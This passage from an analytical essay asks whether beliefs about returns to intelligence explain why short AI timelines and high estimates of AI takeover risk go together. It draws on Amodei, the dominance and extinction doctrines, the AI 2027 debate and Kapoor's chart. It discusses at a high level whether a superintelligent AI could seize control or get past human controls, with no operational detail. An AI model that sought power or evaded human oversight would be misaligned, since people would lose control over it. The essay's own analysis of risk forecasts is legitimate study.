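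These cases damage the common-cause claim less than they seem to. People who believe in large returns think a transformative AI needs less ability, and that its effects will follow sooner once it arrives, but this belief can't lead them to expect a near date while AI is still very weak. Suppose that in 2014 large returns implied a 5 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, and small returns implied 1 percent. A forecaster who was 90 percent sure of large returns would have said 4.6 percent, and one who was 10 percent sure would have said 1.4 percent. The difference is about 3 points, compared with 40 in the example for 2035. So if the claim is right, the link between near dates and high risk should have grown stronger as AI improved. Old surveys that asked the same people about both could show whether it did.

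### Near dates with different fears

Amodei expects powerful AI soon, thinks bottlenecks will slow its effects, and takes the risk of takeover seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that such AI could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. He compares it to a country of 50 million geniuses and thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He answers the objection that it would have no body by arguing that it could take control of existing robots and cars, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. But he rejects the view that training will inevitably, or even probably, make AI seek power. He points out that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training data and don't pursue one narrow goal.

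Amodei's position is consistent, because he expects bottlenecks to limit an AI much more in curing diseases than in taking power. But it counts against the idea that a single belief about returns drives both forecasts. Suppose beliefs about returns in production have a correlation of 0.6 with short timelines, and beliefs about returns in conflict have a correlation of 0.6 with high risk estimates. The correlation between short timelines and high risk estimates would be 0.36 if these are the same belief, but only 0.18 (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6) if they are separate beliefs with a correlation of 0.5. The link should therefore be weaker if more people think like Amodei.

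Other people expect superintelligence soon but have little fear of losing control of it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls one such view the dominance doctrine and associates it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Its supporters think that whoever first builds superintelligence will keep control of it and could easily disarm every rival. Some expect this as early as 2026 to 2029. Supporters of what the paper calls the extinction doctrine largely share these expectations about pace and power, but they think developers will lose control of the AI.

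The two camps therefore agree about dates and returns but disagree about risk. Suppose both think a superintelligence that turned against people would win 80 percent of the time. If one camp sees a 5 percent chance of it turning against people and the other sees a 90 percent chance, their estimates of takeover are 4 percent and 72 percent. A survey of only these two camps would find almost no link between dates and risk, because nearly everyone in it expects AI soon. The link can appear only in a wider group that includes people who expect AI to change the world slowly.

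Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations that worry about superintelligence. They built their categories from published statements, without counting how many people hold each view, and they admit that many people fit more than one category. For example, they cite some of Amodei's and Sam Altman's essays as examples of a third doctrine, in which AI does most jobs but leaves countries and economies recognisable. Yet they also list Amodei's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, as 10 to 25 percent.

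Beliefs about returns to intelligence do seem to explain why the *AI 2027* team and their critics Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about risk. In a joint statement in Asterisk, both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will continue to have faults that tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor thought other ways of controlling AI would help to contain the harm, while the *AI 2027* team expected those controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. The two sides differ much less about whether AI will have bad goals than about whether a very intelligent AI could get past people trying to stop it.

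### Executives and critics in one corner

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues charted attitudes to AI on two axes. The vertical axis is how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform the world, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take the bottlenecks. People who think superintelligence will sweep the bottlenecks aside are in the top left corner. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI executives there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. People who want to fit AI into existing professions and institutions are in the bottom right. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves at the top right, because they take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously.

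The top left corner roughly corresponds to the belief in large returns. If that belief determined estimates of risk, the executives and the critics should give similar estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned chances of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 percent, while Yudkowsky's estimate is close to 100 percent. All of these are far above the 0.12 percent that the sceptics gave in *Roots of Disagreement*, although the definitions of catastrophe differ. So the executives partly fit the pattern of short timelines and high risk. They differ from their critics at least as much in how they respond to the risk, since they continue to build the technology.

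Amodei, however, is a poor example of someone who ignores bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues link to his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* to illustrate the expectation of a century of progress within a few years, a view they say often ignores bottlenecks. The essay's forecast is fast, but it already allows for the bottlenecks he lists.

The chart is a sketch of opinions and contains no survey data. Asking people to place themselves on it would help test the common-cause claim. If most fall near the line from the top left corner to the bottom right, one belief about returns summarises their views fairly well. Kapoor and colleagues say that few people work in their own corner, the top right, where people expect powerful AI soon but slow effects from it. They say this has polarised the debate, which suggests that many people do fall near the line. If many people are in the top right corner instead,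 the dates someone forecasts for AI's capabilities will be a much poorer guide to how much they fear takeover.
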